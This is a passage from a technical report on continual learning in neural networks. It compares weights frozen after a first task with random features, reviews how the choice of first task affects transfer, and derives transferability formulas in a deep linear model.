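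The inherited matrix may not be the cause of these gaps. A first-layer unit that learned to detect a pen stroke on task 1 will, on task 2, add up pixels scattered across the digit. Fast weights can scale each pixel but cannot move it, so for later tasks the first layer of W should behave much like a random matrix with the same range of values. If so, inheritance neither helps nor harms much in that layer. Testing whether the same holds for the layers above would require a random-weight control, which Wortsman and colleagues did not run on these tasks.

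Other features of the set-up could explain the gap. Because there were so many tasks, Wortsman and colleagues rescaled the final layer with fast weights instead of training a separate head for each task, so later tasks inherited even their classifier from task 1. Supermasks on random weights averaged 95.98% in the same network, although that method also had to infer the task from a single image. A fixed matrix therefore does not necessarily lower accuracy by 4 points, and BatchEnsemble's small number of adjustable parameters is at least as likely a cause as the content of W.

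The RotatedMNIST results also suggest that unsuitable features are not the main problem. If they were, rotating the digits should do less damage than shuffling their pixels, because rotation leaves the pen strokes intact. But across 36 tasks, each rotated 10 degrees further than the last, BatchEnsemble scored 92.40% against 98.01% for separate networks, a larger gap than on shuffled pixels. This comparison is only suggestive, because the rotations cover the full circle and many are far from the first task.

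### Random features against features frozen after the first task

The closest recent repeat of the control is in *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (Jučas and Pan, 2026), which uses the class-incremental setting with no stored examples and no training on outside data.

Four of the methods in their comparison train a ResNet-18 on the first task, freeze it, and then update only a classifier on top. DS-AL, the strongest of the four on CIFAR-100 and on a subset of ImageNet, computes its classifier with a formula that gives the same result whether the classes arrive one task at a time or all together. Splitting the same classes into more tasks therefore affects DS-AL mainly by shrinking the first task, the only one that shapes the features.

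Jučas and Pan's method, CIRCLE, never trains its features. It passes each image through a few random convolutions and then through random recurrent networks that sweep across its patches in four directions. It repeats this with many random draws of the weights and fits linear classifiers to the resulting features. Jučas and Pan also replaced these features with those of ordinary randomly initialized networks, including a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy over all classes at the end of training.

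| How the features arose | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on 10 classes, then frozen | 41.76% | 45.56% |
| ResNet-18 trained on 5 classes, then frozen | 34.89% | 32.91% |
| ResNet-18 trained on 2 classes, then frozen | 25.84% | 23.02% |
| ResNet-18 trained on 1 class, then frozen | 15.02% | 15.35% |
| Random ResNet-18 | 31.0% | 28.3% |
| CIRCLE's structured random features | 45.3% | 39.7% |

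The value of the inherited features depends heavily on how many classes the first task had. Features learned from five classes beat a random network of the same design by about 4 points on both datasets, but features learned from two classes scored 5 points below it. With ten classes on the ImageNet subset, the inherited features beat even CIRCLE. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best of the four frozen methods reached 27.81% after a first task of ten classes, while a random ResNet-18 reached at most 14.0%.

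The crossing point between two and five classes is only approximate, because the random networks had advantages that the frozen ones did not. Jučas and Pan combined the features of several random networks, averaged the predictions of several classifiers, and tuned how many of each to use for each design. The one-class row suggests how much this could matter. A network trained on one class has had almost nothing to tell apart, so its features should be about as good as random ones, yet it scored about half as high as the random networks. Either training on a single class damages the features badly, or a good part of the random networks' score comes from the combining and the classifier. If the second explanation is right, the comparison understates the value of inheritance, and first tasks of fewer than five classes may already help.

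The random baseline also varies widely. With the same kind of classifier and each design tuned separately, the random feature extractors in this study ranged from 13.6% to 45.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The classifier mattered as much. When Jučas and Pan kept CIRCLE's features but assigned each image to the class with the nearest average, accuracy fell from 45.3% to 14.96%. An inherited matrix can therefore look very valuable or worthless against random weights, depending on which random design the researchers choose and how well the trained parts can use it. The CIFAR-100 control showed a smaller effect of the same kind, where replacing the head with fast weights cut the value of inheritance by three-quarters.

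### Random features against features that keep training

Random features do even better against networks that learn from a stream of examples seen only once. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) expanded the raw pixels of each image into about 25,000 numbers with a random transformation chosen before any data arrived. Their classifier, RanDumb, stores the average of each class and a single matrix describing how the features vary together. It sees each image once and does not store it.

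The table compares it with the best competing method that stored no examples, when each task added one new class. The last column shows the results of a network trained in one pass over the data from all classes mixed together.

| Dataset | Random features | Best competing method | All classes together, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.6% | 58.9% | 74.2% |
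| CIFAR-100 | 28.6% | 26.5% | 33.0% |
| miniImageNet | 17.7% | 14.9% | 25.3% |

The random features also scored lower than competing methods in several cases where those methods could store old examples. With 1,000 stored images, one simple method reached 61.2% on CIFAR-10, and another reached 13.3% on TinyImageNet against 11.6% for random features. Prabhu and colleagues limit their conclusion to training in a single pass with few or no stored examples.

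The classifier accounts for part of the accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same classifier scored 19.0% on raw pixels, and a simpler classifier scored 12.0% on the random features. Using random features instead of raw pixels therefore added 9.6 points, and using the better classifier instead of the simpler one added 16.6.

These experiments compare random features with features that kept changing, so the trained network may do worse because of forgetting, too little training, or both. A W frozen after the first task cannot forget, so only the effect of too little training carries over to that case. Even the network that saw all the CIFAR-100 classes mixed together reached only 33.0% in one pass, so a matrix trained in one pass on a small first task could easily be no better than a random one. The Wortsman experiments used 250 passes per task, which gave the first task far more opportunity to produce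 useful features.

Donghi, Zambon and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Randomized Representations in Online Continual Graph Learning*, found a similar pattern for graphs, where the items to classify are linked, as papers are by citations. The items arrive in a stream, and the network sees each one once. A random network that gathers information from each item's neighbours, with a trained linear classifier on top, reached 64.03% on the CoraFull benchmark, compared with 40.45% for the best continual method with a trained graph network. Across six benchmarks, the gain from the random network ranged from 4.4 to 31.2 points.

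Donghi and colleagues also trained on all of CoraFull at once, rather than as a sequence of tasks. The trained graph network then scored 67.55%, and a linear classifier on the random features scored 66.10%, so on this benchmark training the features could raise accuracy only slightly, while forgetting could lower it a great deal. On ordinary photographs, however, a random ResNet-18 falls far short of a fully trained one. The graph results therefore show that a random W can suffice when the input features are already informative, but they are weak evidence about images. Donghi and colleagues add that other methods may do better when training is not limited to one pass.

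*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) argues that a large enough random projection roughly preserves the distances between inputs, so training improves the features little, while each update interferes with earlier tasks. In three small comparisons, random features matched or beat learned ones, in one case 81.95% to 80.85%. The paper concludes that very large continual-learning systems should freeze their feature extractor. But interference only affects weights that keep training, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a frozen random matrix to one trained on the first task and then frozen. Preserving distances also does not make classes easy to separate, as the random ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-100 show.

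### Measuring transfer above random features

Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026), in *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning*, measure transfer against a random baseline. After each task they score a linear classifier for the next task on the frozen features, much as Chen and colleagues proposed, but they subtract the score of the same kind of classifier on untrained features. They apply this measure to their own method, which replays generated examples of old classes, and to seven others.

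| Benchmark | Classifier on untrained features | Change after earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST (digits) | 97.2% | −5.7 to +1.5 points |
| Split-Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.5% | +11.1 to +12.8 points |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 18.5% | +34.2 to +52.3 points |

Results depended more on the benchmark than on the method. On clothing, all eight methods were within 1.7 points of each other, including plain training with no protection against forgetting. On digits, random features already separate the classes almost perfectly, so earlier tasks could add little, and they slightly hurt most methods. After plain training on earlier digits, later digits were classified 4.3 points less accurately than from an untrained network's features. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar but larger loss for shape after training on colour.

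The large gains on CIFAR-100 are much harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues report that the methods they compared against used convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen. If the untrained baseline did not have those layers, much of the gain could come from CIFAR-10 rather than the earlier tasks. The two methods with the highest gains also had about 140 million parameters, against 11 million for the others, so Smith and colleagues say the gains cannot be credited to replay alone. Comparing networks of such different sizes with a single baseline score adds to the problem, because random features also improve with size. Prabhu and colleagues found that going from 1,000 to 25,000 random features added 7 points on CIFAR-100.

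The networks in this study kept training throughout, so even the clean result on clothing reflects weights that changed over a series of tasks. For a frozen W, the equivalent test would fit the classifier after the first task only and then track its score across all the later tasks. This would separate the quality of the inherited features from the limits of the fast weights or masks added later.

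## Changing the first task

The random-weight control does not show which first task to choose. To find out, researchers change the first task and keep the method and the later tasks the same. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos did this with DAN, which builds each later task's filters as weighted sums of a frozen network's filters.

### Eight datasets as first tasks

Rosenfeld and Tsotsos used eight image collections: everyday objects (Caltech-256), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs, house numbers, pedestrians, handwritten characters (Omniglot), plankton, and sketches of objects. They trained a VGG-B network on each collection, froze its filters, and used DAN to learn the others. VGG-B is a convolutional network without residual connections. They also tried a base network trained on ImageNet and one with random weights.

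| Base network | Mean accuracy, all eight datasets | Mean without sketches and Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a separate network for each dataset, from scratch) | 87.32% | 90.20% |
| ImageNet | 86.46% | 89.38% |
| Sketches | 83.70% | 85.57% |
| Caltech-256 | 79.91% | 83.62% |
| Random weights | 76.29% | 80.50% |
| Pedestrians | about 75% | not reported |

The middle column overstates the sketch base's lead. The sketch base's mean includes its 69.2% accuracy on sketches, which were its first task and so involve no transfer. The Caltech-256 mean likewise includes that network's accuracy on its own first task. On the six datasets that were new to both networks, the sketch base leads by 2.0 points instead of 3.8.

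The pedestrian base, trained only to tell whether a small picture contains a pedestrian, did worse than random weights. It averaged about 72% on the other seven datasets, assuming its mean includes its own dataset as the other means do, while random weights averaged 74% on those seven. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos give no spread across runs, so a gap this small could be chance. But training on pedestrians clearly brought none of the benefit that training on sketches or ImageNet did.

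They also tested how well each network transferred without DAN by retraining only the last layer. Average accuracy across the datasets ranged from 24.4% for the pedestrian network to 55.6% for the Caltech-256 network. The four worst starting points were pedestrians, house numbers, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, which have between 2 and 43 classes, while the four best have more than 100 classes each. The number of images doesn't explain the difference, since the house-number dataset is much larger than Caltech-256.

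Retraining every layer raised all the averages, but the same four datasets still had the lowest, between 60.0% and 70.9%, while the rest were above 80%. The pedestrian network reached 60.1% with full retraining and about 75% when DAN adapted it. Unrestricted training can learn any filter that DAN can, so the pedestrian weights must also have been a poor starting point for training, at least with the settings used.

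### Results for each later dataset

The means hide large differences between the later datasets. In the table, a dash marks a base network's own first task.

| Later dataset | Random base | Caltech-256 base | Sketch base | ImageNet base | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.1% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| Traffic signs | 90.9% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| House numbers | 90.4% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
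| Caltech-256 | 84.6% | – | 86.9% | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| Pedestrians | 91.3% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 92.9% |
| Omniglot | 80.6% | 81.0% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Plankton | 61.7% | 63.6% | 69.6% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Sketches | 42.7% | 49.4% | – | 63.2% | 69.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the ImageNet base beat random weights by 23.5 points and nearly matched a separate network. On Omniglot it beat random weights by only 0.7 points, so training on a million photographs gave the filters almost nothing useful for recognising handwritten characters. The sketch base gained 4.8 points on Omniglot, probably because sketches and characters are both line drawings.

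Pretraining on photographs lowered accuracy on drawings even when the filters were not frozen. When Rosenfeld and Tsotsos fine-tuned the whole ImageNet network, it reached 83.8% on Omniglot and 65.4% on sketches, 3 to 4 points below networks trained from scratch. Freezing the filters and adapting them with DAN lowered accuracy by about 2 more points. The ImageNet base beat networks trained from scratch on only two of eight datasets, Caltech-256 (by 4.0 points) and pedestrians (by 5.8 points).

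Transfer between two datasets can also work better in one direction than the other. Caltech-256 came within 1.3 points of a separate network when it used the sketch base, while sketches fell 19.8 points short with the Caltech-256 base. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos conclude that features from drawings suit photographs better than the reverse. Compared with a random base, however, sketches gained 6.7 points from the Caltech-256 base, and Caltech-256 gained only 2.3 from the sketch base. The random base already did well on Caltech-256, which left little to gain. The sketch base closed 64% of the gap between the random base and a separate network, compared with 25% for the Caltech-256 base, which again favours drawings as the first task.

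Two base networks can work better than one, but only if the method chooses between them for each task. When Rosenfeld and Tsotsos fed features from the Caltech-256 and sketch bases into the same classifier, it did no better than with the sketch base alone. When they used the sketch base for Omniglot and sketches, and the ImageNet base for everything else, mean accuracy rose to 87.76%, slightly above that of separate networks.

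### A first filter for the wrong colour

Rosenfeld and Tsotsos built a very small test to find out how a first task can completely block a later one. Each image shows a coloured bar one pixel wide on a blank background, and the network must identify which of five lengths it is, so guessing scores 20%. The network has one 5 × 5 filter in its first layer, 20 filters in its second, and two fully connected layers. They trained it on 750 images, tested it on 250, and repeated each version 20 times.

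The network reached 100% accuracy when its first filter was frozen as a detector for bars of the right colour and direction. When the bars changed to a colour the filter ignores, accuracy fell to chance, because the filter then gives the same output for every image and the later layers have nothing to learn from.

Letting the wrong-colour filter train helped only partly. Some runs reached good accuracy, but the average was around 50%. A network with all its weights trained from random values reached 100% every time, although it learned more slowly at first than the network with the right filter. A bad inherited filter can therefore do harm even when it is not frozen, probably because a filter with a constant output can end up in the flat part of the non-linear function. There, small changes to its weights do not affect the error, so training cannot move it.

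Adding random noise to the wrong-colour filter let the network learn the later task, even with the filter frozen. The noise gives the filter small non-zero weights on the other colour, and later layers can amplify the resulting signal. The filter therefore blocks the other colour completely only if its weights on that colour are exactly zero, or so close to zero that the signal is lost. Ordinary training rarely produces such weights.

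A frozen filter for bars in the wrong direction made the network less efficient but did not lose information. The best run came close to 100%, but the average was lower because the second layer had to compute the bar's length from the filter's responses at neighbouring positions. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos expect such effects to shrink in networks with many filters per layer, and they saw no total failure on the eight real datasets.

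### How many classes the first task covers

If narrow first tasks transfer badly, adding classes to the first task should help. Jučas and Pan's results with frozen networks fit this prediction, since features learned from five classes beat random features and features learned from two did not.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Bayesian Model based on a Fixed Pre-trained Feature Extractor*, tested a wider range of class counts on photographs of skin diseases. They trained a 101-layer residual network on 153 diseases, froze it, and then added other diseases a few at a time. Their method stores a short summary of each feature's values for each new disease, and assigns an image to the disease whose summaries fit it best. Its final accuracy was 58.4% on a set of seven diseases and 63.1% on a set of 40. Accuracy generally fell as they cut the number of training diseases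 step by step from 153 to ten.

Removing diseases also removed images, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fewer diseases from that of fewer images. With random weights, accuracy was only 21% on the seven diseases and 6% on the 40, where guessing would give 14% and 2.5%. Those low scores probably reflect the classifier as much as the features. The method treats features as independent, whereas Jučas and Pan's random features did much better with a classifier that accounts for how features vary together.

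*An Analysis of Initial Training Strategies for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (Petit, Soumm and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 ways of preparing the initial network. Each was tested with three learning methods, 16 datasets and two ways of dividing the classes, which made 1,248 experiments in total. One division spread the classes equally over ten steps, and the other put half of them in the first step. Two of the methods, DSLDA and FeTrIL, freeze the network after the first step and update only the classifier. The table gives their average accuracy with a ResNet-50.

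| What the network trained on before the freeze | DSLDA | FeTrIL |
|---|---|---|
| The first step's classes only | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| ImageNet only | 61.4% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet, then the first step's classes (last layers only) | 65.3% | 68.4% |

ImageNet was the better first task on average, and also training on the first step's classes improved results further, so a broad first task and a closely related one seem to help in different ways. But fine-tuning on the first step's classes can also reduce accuracy. Petit and colleagues took a transformer (the design behind most language models) trained on about 150 million images and fine-tuned its last layers on those classes, and FeTrIL's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 39.2%. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of fine-tuning transformers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the new classes were too narrow.

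Training only on the first step's classes still gave the best result in four of the 32 combinations of dataset and class division. It did better than the pretrained networks on a dataset of the faces of 1,000 people, which look little like ImageNet photographs. Results also depended on the number of initial classes. With ten, training on the first classes alone did worse than all the ImageNet-pretrained strategies that had previously looked no better than it. With 100, no strategy was significantly better than any other, although fewer experiments had that many initial classes.

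Petit and colleagues report that the choice of initial training explained more of the variation in average accuracy than the dataset or the learning method did. This is partly because their average counts the first step's classes again at every later step, which favors networks that are good at the first task, regardless of transfer. When they accounted for first-step accuracy, the share of variation explained by the initial training dropped from 0.32 to 0.10, below the 0.22 explained by the learning method.

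Feillet, Popescu and Hudelot (2025), in *A Reality Check on Pre-training for Exemplar-free Class-Incremental Learning*, found the same dependence on class count more directly. Adding classes from an outside dataset to the first task raised accuracy when the first task had few classes of its own and made little difference otherwise. Images generated by a diffusion model were not necessarily more useful for this purpose than well-chosen ImageNet classes.

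Even training on 1,000 classes of photographs doesn't prepare a network for every later task. In *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?*, Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025) generated images of random noise and split them into two classes using a fixed, randomly weighted sum of all the pixels. A convolutional network trained on the raw images reached about 80% accuracy. A classifier trained on the frozen features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that relying on frozen features involves a hidden assumption about later data.

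That is true in general, but this experiment doesn't prove that ImageNet training caused the failure. ResNet-18 averages its final features over all positions in the image, while the rule depends on the value of each individual pixel. A ResNet-18 with random weights might also fail, but Bayle and colleagues did not test one.

### Which classes the network learns together

First tasks with the same number of classes can still produce different features. Bayle and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to tell white horses from white unicorns. Only the horn separates the two, so the network doesn't need to represent legs, manes or tails, and few of its features would be reusable in a later task involving cows.

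They looked for this effect in CIFAR-10 by training one network on airplanes and birds (92.0% accuracy) and another on airplanes and frogs (94.3%). For each airplane picture, they calculated which pixels would change each network's answer most. The two networks relied on different parts of the same pictures. This comparison is visual and shows only which features a network uses to decide. A later task might still recover the unused features from a frozen W, since such features stayed readable in Hermann and Lampinen's networks.

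Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Mimicking the Oracle*, measured how the number of classes in the first task affects a network's features. They trained four ResNet-18 networks on 10, 25, 50 and 100 ImageNet classes, collected the features of all images in one class, and calculated how much of their variation lay along each direction. In the network trained on ten classes, about ten directions accounted for nearly all the variation. The more classes a network had trained on, the more evenly the variation spread across directions.

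A plausible reason why narrow first tasks transfer badly is that they don't require features that later tasks need. For example, pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, but a network that only has to separate dogs from trucks can ignore most of those differences, including the ones it would later need to tell breeds apart.

Shi and colleagues then tried to produce the even spread without adding classes, by penalizing features that rise and fall together within a class during the first task's training. The penalty is the average squared correlation between pairs of features within each class. With two features whose correlation is ρ, the variation along the two main directions is 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.9, these are 1.9 and 0.1, so the features lie almost on a line. If ρ is 0, both are 1. Shi and colleagues prove that reducing the squared correlations always makes the variation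 more even, for any number of features.

Across three existing methods, the penalty barely changed accuracy on the first task but raised average accuracy over the whole sequence by about 1 to 3 points. With LUCIR, one of these methods, the gain on CIFAR-100 grew from 1.0 point with ten classes per later step to 3.9 points with two. Training on the first task can therefore prepare a model better for later tasks without improving first-task accuracy, and high first-task accuracy doesn't guarantee useful features.

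The penalty helped much less than adding classes to the first task. On 100 ImageNet classes with ten per later step, LUCIR's average accuracy rose from 57.0% with ten initial classes to 70.6% with 50, while the penalty added at most 2.0 points for any number of initial classes. Better features don't account for all of the 13.6-point gain, because starting with 50 classes also leaves fewer steps in which to forget. All three methods also stored old examples and kept training the network after the first task. No one has tested whether decorrelated features would help a frozen W as much, though a frozen W has more to gain because it cannot acquire the missing features later.

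### Pairs of related tasks

The image experiments compare first tasks that differ in many ways at once. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (Shan, Minni and Duncker, 2025) instead uses tasks with known common parts. A recurrent network, which processes its input one moment at a time, receives a stimulus that indicates a direction and has to respond in that direction or the opposite one. In "delay" tasks, the stimulus stays visible. In "memory" tasks, it disappears and the network has to remember it. In "decision" tasks, the network compares two stimuli and responds to the stronger or the weaker one.

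Shan and colleagues' network has a separate small set of weights for each phase of a task, such as waiting, seeing the stimulus or responding. A second system infers the current phase and switches on its weights, so tasks that share a phase also share its weights. They trained the network on one task and then another, and compared its error on the second task with that of a network that learned that task first.

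Almost every pair showed positive transfer, in that the second task's error fell faster. The exception was memory tasks that followed a delay or decision task, where the error fell quickly at first but sometimes settled slightly above that of a network trained from scratch. Judged by learning speed, these pairs would count as successes. Memory tasks benefited reliably only from other memory tasks, with which they share more phases.

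The same network also provides a best case for freezing. Shan and colleagues trained it on three tasks that together contained every phase of a fourth, froze all its weights, and let only the phase-inferring system learn the new combination. It reached about 83% accuracy within 40 trials. Three other methods, which kept training all their weights, had reached between 53% and 64% after 512 trials. Freezing did little harm because the fourth task contained no new phases. Such complete coverage is easy to arrange when tasks are designed around common phases, but training first on photographs does not guarantee it for a later task.

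### The effect of the architecture

Comparisons within a single network design can't show whether a first task is good in general or only for that design. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos provide some evidence that the design matters. They also ran DAN on the Visual Decathlon, a benchmark of ten image datasets, using a 28-layer network with residual connections and ImageNet as the first task. Four of the later datasets had also appeared in the VGG-B experiment. The table gives DAN's accuracy with the ImageNet base minus that of a separate network trained from scratch.

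| Later dataset | VGG-B | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | −0.6 | +1.9 |
| House numbers | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| Pedestrians | +5.8 | +0.1 |
| Omniglot | −5.6 | +0.9 |

With the residual network, DAN matched or beat separate networks on all nine later datasets. The largest gains were 29.8 points on flowers and 18.8 on textures, both of which have few training images. DAN was also slightly better on Omniglot, where ImageNet features had looked harmful. Residual connections may explain some of this. But the data splits and training settings also differed, and Rosenfeld and Tsotsos took the from-scratch scores for the residual network from another group's paper.

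With the residual network, how much the first task helped also depended on the method that reused its weights. Training only a new head on the same ImageNet features beat training from scratch on flowers and textures but lost on the other seven datasets, by 53 points on house numbers. DAN, which can mix the old filters, beat or nearly matched training from scratch on those seven. A method such as BatchEnsemble, which can rescale the old filters but not mix them, would probably fall somewhere in between, so the ranking of first tasks under DAN may not hold for it.

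## What solvable models predict

In the experiments so far, task similarity, the amount of data and the method all vary together, and nobody can say exactly how similar two image datasets are. A solvable model is much simpler than a real network, but the researcher can set task similarity as a number and derive a formula for each method's error. The model in *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) suits the question of inheritance well because the paper compares every result with a baseline trained from scratch.

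### One source task and one target task

Tahir and colleagues use a deep linear network, a stack of weight matrices with no non-linear function between them. It takes d numbers as input and returns one number, xᵀW₁W₂…W_L. The product of the matrices is a single vector β, so the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs however many layers it has.

The first (source) task has correct weights β_s, and the later (target) task has correct weights β_t. Both vectors have length 1, and the angle θ between them measures how much the tasks differ. The tasks are identical at 0°, and at 90° the source weights contain no information about the target weights. The inputs for both tasks are independent draws from a normal distribution. The network trains on unlimited source data but only n target examples, whose labels may be noisy. The ratio γ = n/d is the number of target examples per input dimension.

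The error is the average squared difference between the network's output and the correct output on new inputs. A network that always returns zero has an error of 1. Transferability is the from-scratch network's error minus the transferred network's error, so a positive value means that inheriting the weights helped.

When γ is below 1, many weight vectors fit the target examples perfectly. A network trained from very small random weights finds the shortest one, which is the part of β_t that lies in the span of the n examples. On average, that part contains a fraction γ of the squared length of β_t. Without label noise, the from-scratch error is therefore 1 − γ, which reaches zero once there are as many examples as input dimensions.

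### Why the source task leaves only one direction

After training on the source task, the network computes β_s correctly. Later tasks, however, depend on the product of all the matrices below the head, W = W₁W₂…W_{L−1}, because it produces the features. Using a result by Yun and colleagues, Tahir and colleagues prove that W becomes

W = β_s vᵀ

for some vector v, as the size of the initial weights shrinks to zero. They call this feature sparsification. Every column of W is a multiple of β_s, so every unit in the last hidden layer computes the same weighted sum at a different strength.

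For example, if β_s = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (1, 2), the first unit computes 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ and the second computes twice that. If x₁ rises by 0.6 and x₂ falls by 0.8, neither unit changes, so no head can distinguish the new input from the old one.

Sparsification occurs because training strengthens only the direction that reduces the source error, and very small initial weights add almost nothing in other directions. This is the rich regime, in which training changes the features substantially. In the lazy regime, the features barely move from their random starting values. Real networks fall between the two, but the features of Shi and colleagues' ten-class network narrowed in a similar way, varying along only about ten directions within a class.

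### The error that frozen features cannot remove

If W is frozen, the head can only choose a number b and output b·β_sᵀx. The best choice is b = cos θ. This leaves the part of β_t that is perpendicular to β_s, which has squared length sin²θ. With n examples and label noise of variance σ², the expected error is

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2).

The second term shrinks as data arrives, but the first does not depend on n. Without noise, and with many inputs and γ below 1, transferability is therefore

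(1 − γ) − sin²θ = cos²θ − γ.

At γ = 0.5, transferability is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25 for tasks 30° apart and 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for tasks 60° apart. Inheritance stops helping when γ, the ratio of examples to inputs, reaches cos²θ. With 500 inputs, this happens at 375 examples for the 30° pair and 125 for the 60° pair, so the same frozen matrix can help the later task in the 60° pair when it has 100 examples and harm it when it has 200. Above γ = 1, a network trained from scratch makes no error, so transferability is −sin²θ and inheritance harms every task that is not a rescaled copy of the first.

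Transfer depends on the angle between the tasks' weight directions, β_s and β_t, which common measures of distance between datasets can misrepresent. Suppose the target reverses every source label, so that β_t = −β_s. The head can correct for this by changing the sign of b, so the frozen features transfer perfectly. Yet with σ = 0.2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is 50 for this pair and only 25 for a pair at 90°, where the frozen features are useless. Tahir and colleagues prove more generally that two tasks can share all their features and still be arbitrarily far apart by such measures.

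### Training all the weights from the inherited start

When fine-tuning trains all the inherited weights on the target task, the network learns the same weights as a from-scratch network in the directions that the target examples cover. In the other directions nothing changes, so it keeps the source weights, while the from-scratch network has weights near zero. Fine-tuning therefore helps when β_s is closer to β_t than zero is, which is true for angles below 60°. Its transferability for γ below 1 is

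(γ − 1)(1 − 2cos θ).

The table gives the errors at γ = 0.5 without label noise, with transferability in brackets.

| Angle between tasks | From scratch | Frozen features | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.25 (+0.25) | 0.13 (+0.37) |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 (−0.25) | 0.50 (0) |
| 80° | 0.50 | 0.97 (−0.47) | 0.83 (−0.33) |

Fine-tuning beats freezing in all three rows, but the two formulas imply that freezing wins when γ is below (1 − cos θ)/2. At 60° and γ = 0.1, the error is 0.75 for the frozen network and 0.90 for both the fine-tuned and from-scratch networks. The frozen network can shrink β_s to half its length, the best length at that angle, whereas the fine-tuned network keeps β_s at full length in the 90% of directions that the examples do not cover.

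Once γ exceeds 1, fine-tuning has no effect on the final error, because only one weight vector fits the data best and training reaches it from any starting point. This result depends on training always reaching the best solution, which is guaranteed for linear networks but not for others. In Rosenfeld and Tsotsos's coloured-bar test, for example, some networks failed to recover from a bad inherited filter even though the filter was trainable.

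The first task in continual learning may be small, so unlimited source data is a generous assumption. Tahir and colleagues also derive the fine-tuning result for limited, noisy source data. With label noise of σ = 0.2, the break-even angle falls only from 60° to about 59° with two source examples per input, but to about 46° with 1.1 examples. Limited, noisy data from the first task can therefore turn a helpful start into a harmful one for the same pair of tasks.

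### Label noise and gains that do not come from features

Noisy target labels favour inheritance. The frozen network fits only one number, so it averages the noise over all n examples, while the from-scratch network lets noise into every direction it fits. For γ below 1, the from-scratch error rises to

(1 − γ) + γσ²/(1 − γ).

When γ, the number of training samples per input dimension, is above 1, learning the new task from scratch gives an excess error of σ²/(γ − 1), where σ is the noise level. With σ = 0.2 and tasks 30° apart, frozen features help up to γ = 1.16, compared with 0.75 without noise. If the noise is stronger than the signal (σ above 1), they help at any angle as long as γ is below 1.

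Both noise terms grow without limit as γ approaches 1, where the network has just enough weights to fit every noisy label exactly, but only by making them very large. The error then falls again as more data arrives, a pattern called double descent. For tasks 60° apart with σ = 0.2, transferability is positive below γ = 0.26, negative between 0.26 and 0.95, positive between 0.95 and 1.05, and negative above 1.05.

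The second positive band appears even without useful features. It exists at 90°, where Tahir and colleagues call it anomalous positive transfer. At γ = 0.98 and σ = 0.2, training from scratch gives an error of 1.98. A frozen network with useless features learns to output almost nothing, which gives an error of about 1, so transfer appears positive by about 0.98.

The band disappeared when Tahir and colleagues gave the from-scratch network weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and tuned its strength. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) likewise defines negative transfer relative to tuned ridge regression, which uses the same kind of penalty. Experiments need an equally well-tuned from-scratch baseline, because a badly tuned one can make any inherited matrix look helpful.

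A ridge penalty on the transferred network's head does not help. With many target examples, the frozen network's error with penalty strength λ is

1 − cos²θ·(1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ)².

At 30°, the error is 0.25 without a ridge penalty and 0.44 with λ = 1. Ridge regression usually helps by shrinking noisy directions that contribute little, but sparsification has left only one direction, the useful one. The error comes from directions that W no longer contains, which a penalty on the head cannot restore.

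### Tests with a non-linear network

Tahir and colleagues then tested whether the same pattern holds in a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A separate network with 100 hidden units defined the target task. They made the source task by deleting a fraction μ of those units, so μ is the share of the target's features that the source lacks. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on the source task, then froze its first layer and trained a new head on the target.

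After source training, the network's features closely matched those of the source task, as sparsification predicts. The part of the target function that these features could not express grew with μ. The error of a network trained from scratch fell as n^−1.18, a rate that Tahir and colleagues measured because no theory predicts it. They predicted that negative transfer would begin where this error fell to the fixed error of the frozen features. The prediction became more accurate as the amount of target data grew, and the pattern resembled that of the noise-free linear model.

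They also tried to prevent the damage during source training by penalizing the first-layer weights for moving away from their random starting values. The source had only 10 of the target's 100 features. Without the penalty, the inherited features transferred poorly at nearly every amount of target data. Using the best of five penalty strengths, one of which was zero, avoided negative transfer. A partly trained matrix can therefore transfer better than a fully trained one.

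However, Tahir and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the target task's error, which is not available to a continual learner during training on the first task. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) studies the broader question of how to train a source model for later transfer.

### Adding fast weights to the linear model

Tahir and colleagues do not study fast weights, but their result extends to BatchEnsemble in a few lines. This derivation is this report's own. Start from the sparsified matrix W = β_s vᵀ and give the later task input scales r, output scales s and a new head w. The adapted matrix is

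diag(r) β_s vᵀ diag(s) = (r ∘ β_s)(v ∘ s)ᵀ.

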